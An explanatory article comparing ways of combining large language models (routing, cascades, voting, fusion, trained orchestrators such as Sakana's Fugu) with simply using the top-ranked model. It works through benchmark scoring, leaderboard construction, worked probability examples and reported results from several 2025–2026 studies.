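# Combining AI models versus picking the best one, and what leaderboards can tell you

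## How models are ranked and how they are combined

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks in response to written requests. Dozens of companies offer such models. Someone who wants the best answer can use a single model, usually the one at the top of a leaderboard, which is a list of models ordered by their scores on one or more tests. Or they can combine several models, for instance by sending each question to the model that seems best suited to it, or by collecting several answers and merging them.

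Organisations rely on seven AI models on average, and 52% chain or orchestrate several, according to a survey by F5, a networking and security software vendor, reported in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). These are a vendor's figures, and an organisation with seven models may still use just one of them for any given question. Reputation has also become a weaker guide to choosing a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, describes a shrinking gap between the top models and growing questions about the reliability of the tests that rank them.

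### How answers become scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule can take several forms. Artificial Analysis, a testing company that publishes a leaderboard called the Intelligence Index, uses most of them and gives the details in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Automatic pass/fail tests give the simplest scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in which a model operates a computer by typing commands. Each task has its own test programs, and the model solves the task only if every test passes. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and reports the percentage of the 198 attempts that succeed.

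Questions with one correct answer allow a simpler check, called exact match. A program extracts the final answer from the model's text, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and compares it with the answer key. The extraction can go wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first used a program that looked for a letter at the start of each reply, and it mis-scored models that write at length. The error shifted Llama-4-Maverick's score by 26 percentage points and scores across the pool by 5 points on average, which is more than many of the gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard. Exact match also fails when an answer can be worded in many ways. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, has open answers, so Artificial Analysis uses another language model, called a judge model, to decide whether each reply agrees with the key.

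Because a research report has no single correct version to compare it with, graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets, and a judge model checks the answer against each criterion. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, a post by Thomas from the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes a benchmark of this type called DRACO, which has 100 research tasks, each with about 39 weighted criteria on accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. Some weights are negative, so a response loses points for, say, dangerous medical advice. A judge model grades every response three times, and the score is an average on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing the judge model can shift the scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays stable. A DRACO score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same judge.

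A model's score also depends on how the benchmark combines its criteria. GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Its headline score counts only answers that meet every criterion. An answer that meets 12 of 13 scores 0 under this rule, but 92% if the criteria are averaged.

Some benchmarks also have judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. A statistical procedure uses many such comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each model, as in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

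### How scores become ranks

A leaderboard for one benchmark sorts models by their scores. An index that covers several benchmarks has to put the scores on one scale and give each benchmark a weight. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index averages nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), with each category weighted at 25%. The index converts an Elo rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 enters the average as 0.5.

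A model's rank depends on which benchmarks an index includes and how it weights them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf, but the two tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the whole index, released that month. Rankings also change quickly. Claude Fable 5 entered the index in June nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model, and by September it was fourth (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A gap of a point or two may also be statistical noise, in which case the models belong to one tier, a group whose scores the benchmark cannot distinguish.

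On tasks that take many steps, a model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. Artificial Analysis runs every model on Terminal-Bench in the same scaffold, with a cap of 500 steps. This keeps the comparison even, but a company that runs the same model in its own scaffold may get better or worse results than the leaderboard shows.

### Five ways to combine models

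Every combined system has a pool, the set of models it can call. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts combination methods by whether the models are combined before any of them answers, while they write, or after they finish. Combining models while they write means blending their probabilities for each next word or part of a word, which is awkward because different models split text using different vocabularies. Routers, cascades, votes, fusion and orchestrators avoid this problem because they handle whole answers.

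A router reads a question and sends it to one model in the pool, which answers the user. Each question therefore requires one model call, plus the compute needed to run the router. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a feature of the coding assistant Copilot that reviews a task and matches it to the best-suited model. Choosing a model can take very little compute. In Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, a language model processes the question and a small added component turns its internal state into one score for each model in the pool. The system then calls the chosen model immediately, without the routing model having to write any text, as the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains.

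A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and to a more expensive one only if the first answer seems uncertain. How well this works depends on the rule for passing a question on. Some cascades check whether the cheap model's probability for its answer exceeds a threshold, some run the cheap model several times and check whether its answers agree, and some use a separate program trained to score the answer. If the cheap model costs *c* per question, the expensive one costs *d*, and the cascade passes on a share *p* of the questions, the average cost per question is *c* + *p* × *d*. With *c* at 1 and *d* at 10, the cascade costs less than the expensive model alone as long as it passes on fewer than nine questions in ten.

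A vote sends the same question to several models and returns the most common answer, so a vote among three models takes three calls. Counting votes requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, some systems return the answer that most resembles the others. One model can also supply all the votes by answering the same question several times. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) calls this a self-ensemble, which makes the model more reliable but cannot draw on the strengths of other models.

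In fusion, several models answer a question and one model writes a new answer from theirs. In OpenRouter's version, a panel of models works on the question in parallel, a judge model lists where their answers agree, contradict each other or leave gaps, and a final model writes the answer from that analysis. A panel of three needs at least five calls, and according to Thomas the whole process takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call. *Beyond One Model* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes the same sequence and advises operators to choose which requests should use fusion instead of running it on all of them. The result depends heavily on the model that writes the final answer, which can be misled when weaker panel members share a mistake.

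An orchestrator is a model trained to decide which other models to call, in what roles, and how to use their work. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, to direct much stronger ones. For each question, it writes a plan in ordinary language that lists the subtask for each step, the model that will do it, and the earlier results that model may see. Fugu-Ultra, Sakana AI's larger system, uses the same method with plans of up to five steps, so a simple question can take up to five calls besides the orchestrator's own, and a long task with many tool calls takes far more. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) picks a model at each turn, without a plan fixed in advance, and gives it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The process can stop once a verifier accepts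 the result.

Product names do not follow these definitions closely. Sakana AI calls Fugu an orchestrator, but it is a router because it picks one model per input, though it can switch models at each step of a long task. GitHub's HydraFusion, despite its name, is part orchestrator and part cascade. It can draft, review and revise work, or move a request to a stronger model when a simpler route falls short (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding*).

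### Ten questions and three models

An invented example illustrates these definitions with numbers. Three models, A, B and C, take a test of ten yes-or-no questions. A tick marks a correct answer.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 7 |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 6 |
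| Model C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 6 |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 7 |
| Oracle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 9 |

Model A is the best single model, meaning the one in the pool with the highest average score on the tasks. The majority vote also scores 7, but takes three times as many calls. B and C outvote A on questions 7 and 8, wrongly on 7 and correctly on 8. The oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that is right if there is one, scores 9. Every model misses question 10, so the co-failure rate, the share of questions that the whole pool gets wrong, is 1 in 10. No router, vote or cascade can score above 9 here, because each returns an answer that some model gave. Fusion could in principle get question 10 right, because its final model writes its own answer, but for the same reason it could get a question wrong that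 all three models had right.

A real router scores somewhere between the oracle and a random choice. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares routing methods with the oracle, the best single model, and a router that picks a model at random. In the example, a random router would average 6.3, worse than using A alone. Suppose questions 1 to 7 are about law and questions 8 to 10 are about chemistry. A router that recognises the subject and sends law to A and chemistry to B scores 9 with ten calls.

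A cascade can also reduce cost. Suppose C costs 1 unit per question and A costs 10, and C's confidence is low only on the four questions it gets wrong (4, 7, 9 and 10). The cascade keeps C's six correct answers and passes the other four questions to A, which gets 4 and 7 right. The cascade scores 8 for 50 units, while A alone scores 7 for 100. If C's confidence were high on every question, the cascade would never call A and would score 6. The whole gain depends on C's confidence being low on exactly the questions it gets wrong, and no actual model's confidence matches its errors that neatly.

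Whether a combination can beat the best model therefore depends on how often another model is right where A is wrong, and on whether the system can tell when that happens. The ten answers don't establish whether A is the best model for a given reader. A leads B by only one question, and if question 7 were replaced with another like question 9, which only B answers correctly, B would win by 7 to 6. The ranking also depends on how the subjects are weighted. A gets all seven law questions right and none of the three in chemistry, B gets four and two, and C gets five and one. An index that gives each subject half the weight puts B first with 62%, C second with 52% and A last with 50%.

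For a lawyer, A alone is as good as the router, since A answers every law question correctly. A chemist who trusts the overall ranking picks the only model that gets no chemistry questions right. The router would be best for someone with a mixture of questions, provided that B really is better at chemistry, but the evidence for that comes from only three questions.

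## The case for combining several models

In the ten-question example, a majority vote only tied with the best model and needed three times as many calls. The classic argument for voting promises a clear gain. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785 to show when a jury will outdo a single juror, and it applies to models without change. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, so that an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. The vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

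- All three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- Two right and one wrong: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The 3 is there because any of the three models can be the one that errs.

The sum is 0.896, so the vote gets 89.6% of the questions right. Errors fall from 20% to 10.4% although no model has improved. A vote among five such models would get 94.2% right.

For voting to help in this way, the models must be right more often than wrong. Three models that each score 40% reach only 35.2% by voting. The models must also be about equally good. If one scores 90% and the other two 70%, the vote scores 86.8%, which is worse than the strongest model alone. The most important condition is that the models make independent errors. If three models that each score 80% all missed the same questions, the vote would also score 80%. Actual models fall somewhere between independent and identical errors, and the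 gain shrinks as their errors overlap more.

People who favour combining models also argue that different models are good at different things. In the technical report on its Fugu systems, Sakana AI describes OpenAI's GPT models as strongest in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Opus models as strongest in software engineering. Even within competitive programming, it says, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at writing out known algorithms, while GPT models are better at combining several ideas to solve the hardest problems. If that is right, a system does better by finding out which model to trust on each question than by taking a plain vote, which counts every model equally and so ignores these differences.

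### Letting the models grade one another

Voting doesn't work for free-text answers, so choosing the best one requires another method. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-PeerReview, which uses four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Each model answers the question once, then scores all four answers, including its own.

How the answers are presented to the judges proved critical. Models tend to give every answer the same mark when they score one at a time, and to favour the first or last when they compare several. The method therefore shows each judge the answers in overlapping groups of three, then shows each group again in reverse order, so every answer gets six scores from each judge. The user receives the answer with the highest average score. A refined version also estimates each judge's reliability from the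 pattern of scores and gives more weight to the more reliable judges.

The refined version averaged 67.8% over four tests, against 62.7% for the best single model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Best model on that test | LLM-PeerReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 62.5 | 75.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.0 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 91.5 | 91.5 (Qwen2.5) | 93.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 69.3 | 69.3 (Qwen2.5) | 71.0 |
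| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 27.6 | 27.6 (Qwen2.5) | 30.2 |
| Average | 62.7 | 65.9 | 67.8 |

Most of the 5.1-point gain comes from the factual questions, on which Qwen2.5 is weak and Llama is strong. Someone who knew to use Llama for those and Qwen2.5 for everything else would average 65.9% without combining anything. Peer scoring averages 1.9 points more than that. It also finds the right model for each kind of question without anyone supplying correct answers, which is very useful to a user who doesn't know in advance which model is good at what.

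Other ways of combining the same four models did much worse. Chen and colleagues report four-test averages for nine of them, including choosing a model at random, and all nine scored below Qwen2.5 alone. Returning the answer that most resembles the others, for example, averaged 60.1%. Peer scoring also loses its advantage when judges see answers one at a time instead of in groups of three. On a sample of 200 questions from each test, its average dropped from 66.8% to 59.7%.

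### Blending the models word by word

Five of the nine methods that fell short combine the models while they generate text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. The simplest blend averages the models' probabilities and draws the next token from the average.

Sampling each word from an average of models gains little because it is the same as picking one model at random at each step and sampling from that model. If model A gives a word probability *a* and model B gives it *b*, the chance of drawing that word is ½*a* + ½*b* either way. The chance of a good next word is therefore the mean of the models' chances, which can't exceed the highest of them. This holds only for random sampling. A system that always takes the word with the highest average probability is closer to holding a vote,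 and can do better than its members.

Multiplying the probabilities gives a different result. Suppose two models are choosing the next word after "The capital of France is":

| | Lyon | Paris | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Product, rescaled | 17.5% | 65% | 17.5% |

The product rule here multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that the row adds up to 100%. It favours the word that has a reasonably high probability in both models, although neither ranks it first. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula that covers both averaging and the product. For models with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the blend is proportional to (*w*₁*p*₁^τ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ^τ)^(1/τ). Setting τ to 1 gives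 the average, and letting it approach 0 gives the product. When τ is above 0, a text remains possible if at least one model allows it, whereas at 0 or below every model must allow it. In the paper's experiments on several text-generation tasks, the product consistently beat averaging, and blended models were more accurate than the best individual model.

They also found that blending one step at a time can give poor results. In a small demonstration, they gave GPT-2, an old model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that suit both. Multiplying probabilities at each step favoured bland endings such as "a great guy", since every word in them is fairly likely under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan". To check which method better matched the intended meaning, the researchers scored the same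 endings under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores correlated with these at 0.958, and the step-by-step scores at only 0.090.

Nobody can compute the whole-text blend exactly, since the number of possible texts is infinite. Chan and colleagues approximate it by writing many drafts in parallel. Their program weights each draft by how well it fits the blend, and periodically drops poor drafts and copies good ones. More drafts bring the result closer to the true blend and can improve the answers. The program writes the drafts byte by byte, so it can combine models that split text differently. But it needs each model's full next-token probabilities, which companies that sell closed models generally don't release, so for now it works mainly with open models.

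### Fusing whole answers

Fusion works with closed models because it needs only their finished text. Junlin Wang and colleagues published an influential version, Mixture-of-Agents, in 2024. In the first layer, several models answer the question. In the next, each model receives the question and all the answers from the layer before, and writes an improved answer. After a few layers, one model writes the final answer. A combination of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GPT-4o, then one of the strongest closed models, scored 57.5%. In that test, a judge model compares answers with a reference answer.

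OpenRouter's Fusion has only one such layer, with a judge model between the panel and the final writer. Each panel member can search the web and open pages. The judge notes agreements, contradictions, gaps and insights that only one answer has. The model that the user called then writes the final answer. Users can choose the panel. They can also give Fusion to a model as a tool, which the model calls only for questions that seem worth the delay.

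Thomas tested panels on DRACO's 100 research tasks in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the final answer in every case.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
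| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

Every panel beat each of its members. The three cheap models scored 43.1%, 53.7% and 60.3% alone, but their fused answers scored within a point of Fable 5 at about half the cost. For someone who can't access or afford Fable 5, this is the strongest result in the table.

In the table, Opus 4.8 rose from 58.8% alone to 65.5% when paired with a second copy of itself, an arrangement researchers call Self-MoA. Replacing the copy with GPT-5.5 added 2.1 points, and including Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third model added another 0.7. Roughly three-quarters of the gain from pairing Opus with GPT-5.5 therefore came from a second attempt and a careful rewrite, and about a quarter came from using a different company's model. Thomas similarly concludes that much of the improvement comes from the synthesis step itself.

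Fable 5 gained 3.7 points when fused with GPT-5.5, but Opus gained 6.7 when fused with itself. Thomas did not fuse Fable 5 with itself, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 helped Fable 5 more than a second Fable 5 would have.

Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks, and its two scores, alone and in a panel, cover only the other 93. They can fairly be compared with each other, but less fairly with the rest of the table. If the blocked tasks counted as zero, Fable 5 would drop to 60.7% and its panel to 64.2%, below Opus with GPT-5.5. The panel's drop is a worst case, because GPT-5.5 might have answered some of those tasks by itself.

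The test also had a fixed budget of tool calls. Thomas suspects that this held Opus 4.8 back, since it tends to do better with more searching, and a panel of two gets two separate rounds of searching. Some of the gain from fusing Opus with itself may therefore come from looking at more sources, which a single model could also do with a bigger budget. Contamination was another problem, because the panel models came across the DRACO grading rubric while searching the web. OpenRouter then blocked the sites that host it. Thomas says that all the published results date from after the block, though the block can't cover copies that nobody has found.

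OpenRouter sells Fusion, and its earlier results are a reason to want someone else to test it too. In May, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported scores of 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.3% for Kimi K2.6 on the same 100 tasks. In June they scored 60.3% and 53.7%, while GPT-5.5's score hardly changed. The June post gives no reason for these increases, which are larger than any gain from fusion in its table. The May results were also less favourable to larger panels, where a weak member can hold the others back. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 raised the score on academic questions by 2.4 points but lowered it on general knowledge by 2.7, leaving the overall score at 65.9%, against 66.0% without it.

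DRACO tests only research reports written from web sources and has none of the long tasks at which Fable 5 excels. Thomas recommends that a coding model do routine work itself and call Fusion for questions such as how to structure a program. He doesn't present Fusion as a replacement for a coding model or for Fable 5.

### Training a model to direct the others

In Fusion, the user or the operator chooses one model to write the final answer to every question. Sakana AI objects that such a system depends too much on that model and struggles to outperform it on subjects it handles badly. Sakana AI instead trains a model to make this choice for each question. Its researchers first tried this in two systems, Trinity, which led to Fugu, and the Conductor, which led to Fugu-Ultra.

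Like Trinity, Fugu uses a small, fast model to choose which model works on a task, but it doesn't assign the roles of thinker, worker and verifier. Sakana AI trained the selection head, the small component that scores the models, and only slightly changed the language model underneath. It broke some of the language model's weight matrices down into directions and a strength for each, and adjusted only the strengths. This leaves few numbers to train, which matters in the second stage.

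The first stage used questions with checkable answers. Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each question and recorded how often it succeeded. It then turned the success rates into soft targets, a set of probabilities that preserves how close the models were. If *r* is a model's success rate, its target is exp(*r*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the models, where τ sets how strongly the targets favour the most successful model. With τ at 0.2, success rates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 give targets of 72%, 27% and 1%. Training pushes the head's probabilities towards these targets, so the head learns that the second model is a reasonable choice and the third a bad one, whereas labelling only the most successful model as right would have treated both as equally wrong.

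Performance on single questions is a poor guide to how models behave over a long job. Some models plan well but are unreliable when they edit files or respond to error messages, and others are less impressive on exam questions but steadier at this kind of work. For the second stage, Sakana AI therefore built whole tasks from sessions collected from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. Nobody could label the right model for each step of such a task, so the company used an evolutionary method. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the trained numbers, runs each copy on whole tasks, averages the most successful ones, giving the best the most weight, and repeats from that average. Sakana AI found this more stable than applying the first stage's training method to the whole tasks.

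Fugu-Ultra writes plans, as the Conductor does, and learned to write them by trial and error. For each training question it produced a group of plans, and other models carried them out. A plan scored 0 if a program couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. Training then made the plans that did better than their group more likely. On long tasks, if every model sees everything the previous ones did, the later models follow the first model's approach and add little, which Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse. Within a plan, each model therefore sees only its own actions and any earlier results the plan passes to it. In a longer conversation, the models share the record of previous plans so that they don't repeat searches.

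In one example from the technical report, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages and then had Opus 4.8 look for risks. Opus found that GPT's test of the server had reached a leftover process instead, and GPT repaired the build. In another example, two models made different mistakes on a question about the rules of a computer game, and a third call combined the correct parts of their answers. A router could not have solved that question. Sakana AI chose these cases to illustrate strategies, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

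The benchmark scores from June 2026 are more informative. The last column shows the best score among the three main models in the pool, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
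| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus, GPT) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT) |
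| MRCR v2 (finding passages in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |
| Average | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three models on seven of the eleven benchmarks. GPT-5.5 has the highest overall average of the three, 70.5, and Fugu-Ultra's is 3.9 points higher. Using the leading model for each benchmark would give an average of 72.8, which is more than half of that gain. Fugu, the router, lands between those two averages. It does well on Terminal-Bench, where it switches to Opus for difficult debugging, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scores ten points lower than it would have by sending every task to Opus.

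The margins are small enough for differences in testing to matter. Sakana AI ran its own systems, but most of the rivals' scores came from elsewhere. Those for SWE-Bench Pro, GPQA Diamond and MRCR v2 came from the models' makers, who may have used other scaffolds. Others came from public leaderboards or the testing companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and Sakana AI ran a few itself. On LiveCodeBench, where Fugu-Ultra's lead is largest, Sakana AI repaired a fault in its testing program that had been rejecting valid solutions, while the rivals' scores came from Vals AI. If Vals AI's program still had the same fault, part of that lead comes from the repair rather than from orchestration. Sakana AI made a similar repair on SciCode.

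Sakana AI also tested its systems on longer work, though the strength of the evidence varies. In one trial, agents spent about 14 hours making 123 successive changes to the training program of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's error averaged 0.9774 over three runs, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. That gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the typical spread between Fugu-Ultra's own runs, which was 0.0019.

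Sakana AI left Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, out of the pool because it had no public access to them. *Sakana Fugu*, the launch announcement, presents this as a selling point. US export controls had recently cut off access to those models, and a customer who depends on one company can suddenly lose its AI, whereas an orchestrator can switch to other models. Matching an unavailable model's performance with available ones is useful to that customer. But it does not show whether an orchestrator could improve on Fable 5 if Fable 5 were in the pool, which a reader with access to the top model would want to know.

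Developers can add new models to the pool without designing a new orchestrator from scratch. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that a July update with newer models raised scores by up to 7.9 points. Version 2.0 followed on September 11, with the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, according to the company's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026). One of the five, SWEFish, is an internal Sakana AI test. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. It scored 74.3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. The pool did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

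The Chartography lead is far too large to attribute to small differences in testing, and it is the best evidence so far that an orchestrator can outperform models stronger than those it calls. But the announcement doesn't give separate scores for the models in the pool, so it is unclear whether the gain came from coordination or from one model that is very good at charts. The companion system, Fugu Max, is designed for low cost, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana AI reports that it had the best score on six of ten benchmarks among similarly priced models.

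### What outside users found

The first outside tests of Fugu came from individual users, and most consisted of one or two attempts to build a game or a small program. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected several in the days after the June launch. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and the results were acceptable but not as good as Fable 5's. Another user spent a five-hour quota on a single request and got a game that needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it ran.

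Fugu Ultra did better in code review, where several developers rated it roughly level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Sakana AI quotes a beta tester who said it found more than twenty problems in code where other tools found about three. The tester didn't say how many of the twenty were real, and false alarms take time to check.

The trials gave different results on cost. One user asked both systems for a copy of the game Crossy Road. Fugu Ultra finished in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred Opus's version. The Decoder also questioned the promise of independence from any one supplier, because Fugu's quality depends on the models in its pool and would suffer if several leading companies restricted access at once.

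## The case for using the single best model

Most of the systems described so far make several model calls for each question. People who prefer a single model ask how well the strongest one would do if it got the whole budget. They also object that a pool nearly always includes weaker models, which can make the group's answer worse than its best member's.

### How weaker models outvote a strong one

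Three models that are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time reach only 86.8% by voting, as noted earlier. With independent errors, that figure is the sum of three cases:

- All three right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441.
- The strong model and exactly one weak model right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.378.
- The strong model wrong and both weak models right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049.

The vote departs from the strong model's answer only when both weak models disagree with it. They correct a mistake on 4.9% of the questions (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) and overrule a right answer on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). Voting therefore lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, and it also triples the number of calls. To break even, the two weaker models would each have to be right 75% of the time, so that corrections (0.1 × 0.75²) and wrong overrulings (0.9 × 0.25²) both came to 5.6%.

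A vote can also give better models more weight. When errors are independent, the best weight for a model that is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 2.20 at 90% and 0.85 at 70%. The two weaker models have a combined weight of about 1.7, too little to overrule the strong one. If the models' accuracies are known, the best weighted vote therefore always returns the strong model's answer and scores 90%, the same as using that model alone.

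The vote does even worse when the weaker models make the same mistakes. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would win every vote and the group would score 70%.

### Several attempts by one model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested what happens when the extra calls go to the best model. Their method, Self-MoA, uses the same instructions as Mixture-of-Agents and changes only the source of the answers. One strong model answers the question six times, with enough randomness that its answers differ, and another model merges them into a final answer. The mixed version merges one answer from each of six models in the same way, so both versions use seven calls.

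On AlpacaEval 2.0, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1% alone. Combining their answers raised the score to 59.1%, while combining six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM-2, raised it to 65.7%. The original Mixture-of-Agents reached 65.1% on this test only by adding layers, which required more model calls. Its developers had also tried using a single model for all the first answers and got worse results, but Li and colleagues suspect that the developers used a weaker model.

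The researchers then applied Self-MoA to two models at the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, with four attempts each. One model's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5%, and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller than WizardLM-2's, but a single call to either model outscored everything built from the original six models. For a user with one kind of task, finding a better model helped more than combining the weaker ones in any way.

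In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried thirteen mixes of six answers from three small specialist models. One was strong in general knowledge (the MMLU test), one in code (CRUX) and one in mathematics (MATH).

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist alone on every test | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Best of the thirteen mixes | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
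| The right specialist for each test, one call | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| The right specialist for each test, Self-MoA | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 63.8 |

Self-MoA's average lead of 3.8 points over mixed models is the gap between the table's last row and the best mix. Nearly half of that lead comes from knowing which specialist to use. In code and mathematics, a single call to the right specialist beat all thirteen mixes.

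If questions from all three tests arrive unlabelled, a user who wants a single model has to choose one for everything. The code specialist had the highest average, and merging six of its attempts scored 59.7%. Two of the thirteen mixes did better, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and those two were the best of thirteen tried on the same questions. Still, all thirteen mixes beat a single call to the code specialist, so merging answers was clearly better than asking one model once.

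To find out why single-model panels did so well, the researchers varied the mix of models and the randomness of their answers, which gave more than 70 different panels. For each panel they measured quality, the average accuracy of the six answering models, and diversity, roughly the number of truly different answers among the six. They then fitted a formula that predicts the merged answer's accuracy:

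accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality and diversity are both measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients, α and β, are directly comparable. On MMLU α was 2.6 and β was 1.8, on CRUX they were 4.5 and 1.4, and on MATH they were 4.7 and 2.8. Both help, but raising quality by one standard deviation helps 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as raising diversity by one. Increasing diversity also tends to lower quality, because the models added for diversity are usually worse.

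Mixing should therefore work best when the models are about equally good, and the results partly confirm this. Adding Llama-3.1-8B to 30 merged attempts by Qwen2-7B, which scores about the same alone on MMLU, raised the score by about 2 points. Adding the code specialist, which is 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. But equal strength did not guarantee a gain. In another test, merging three answers from Qwen and three from Llama scored 70.7%, compared with 71.3% for merging six from Llama.

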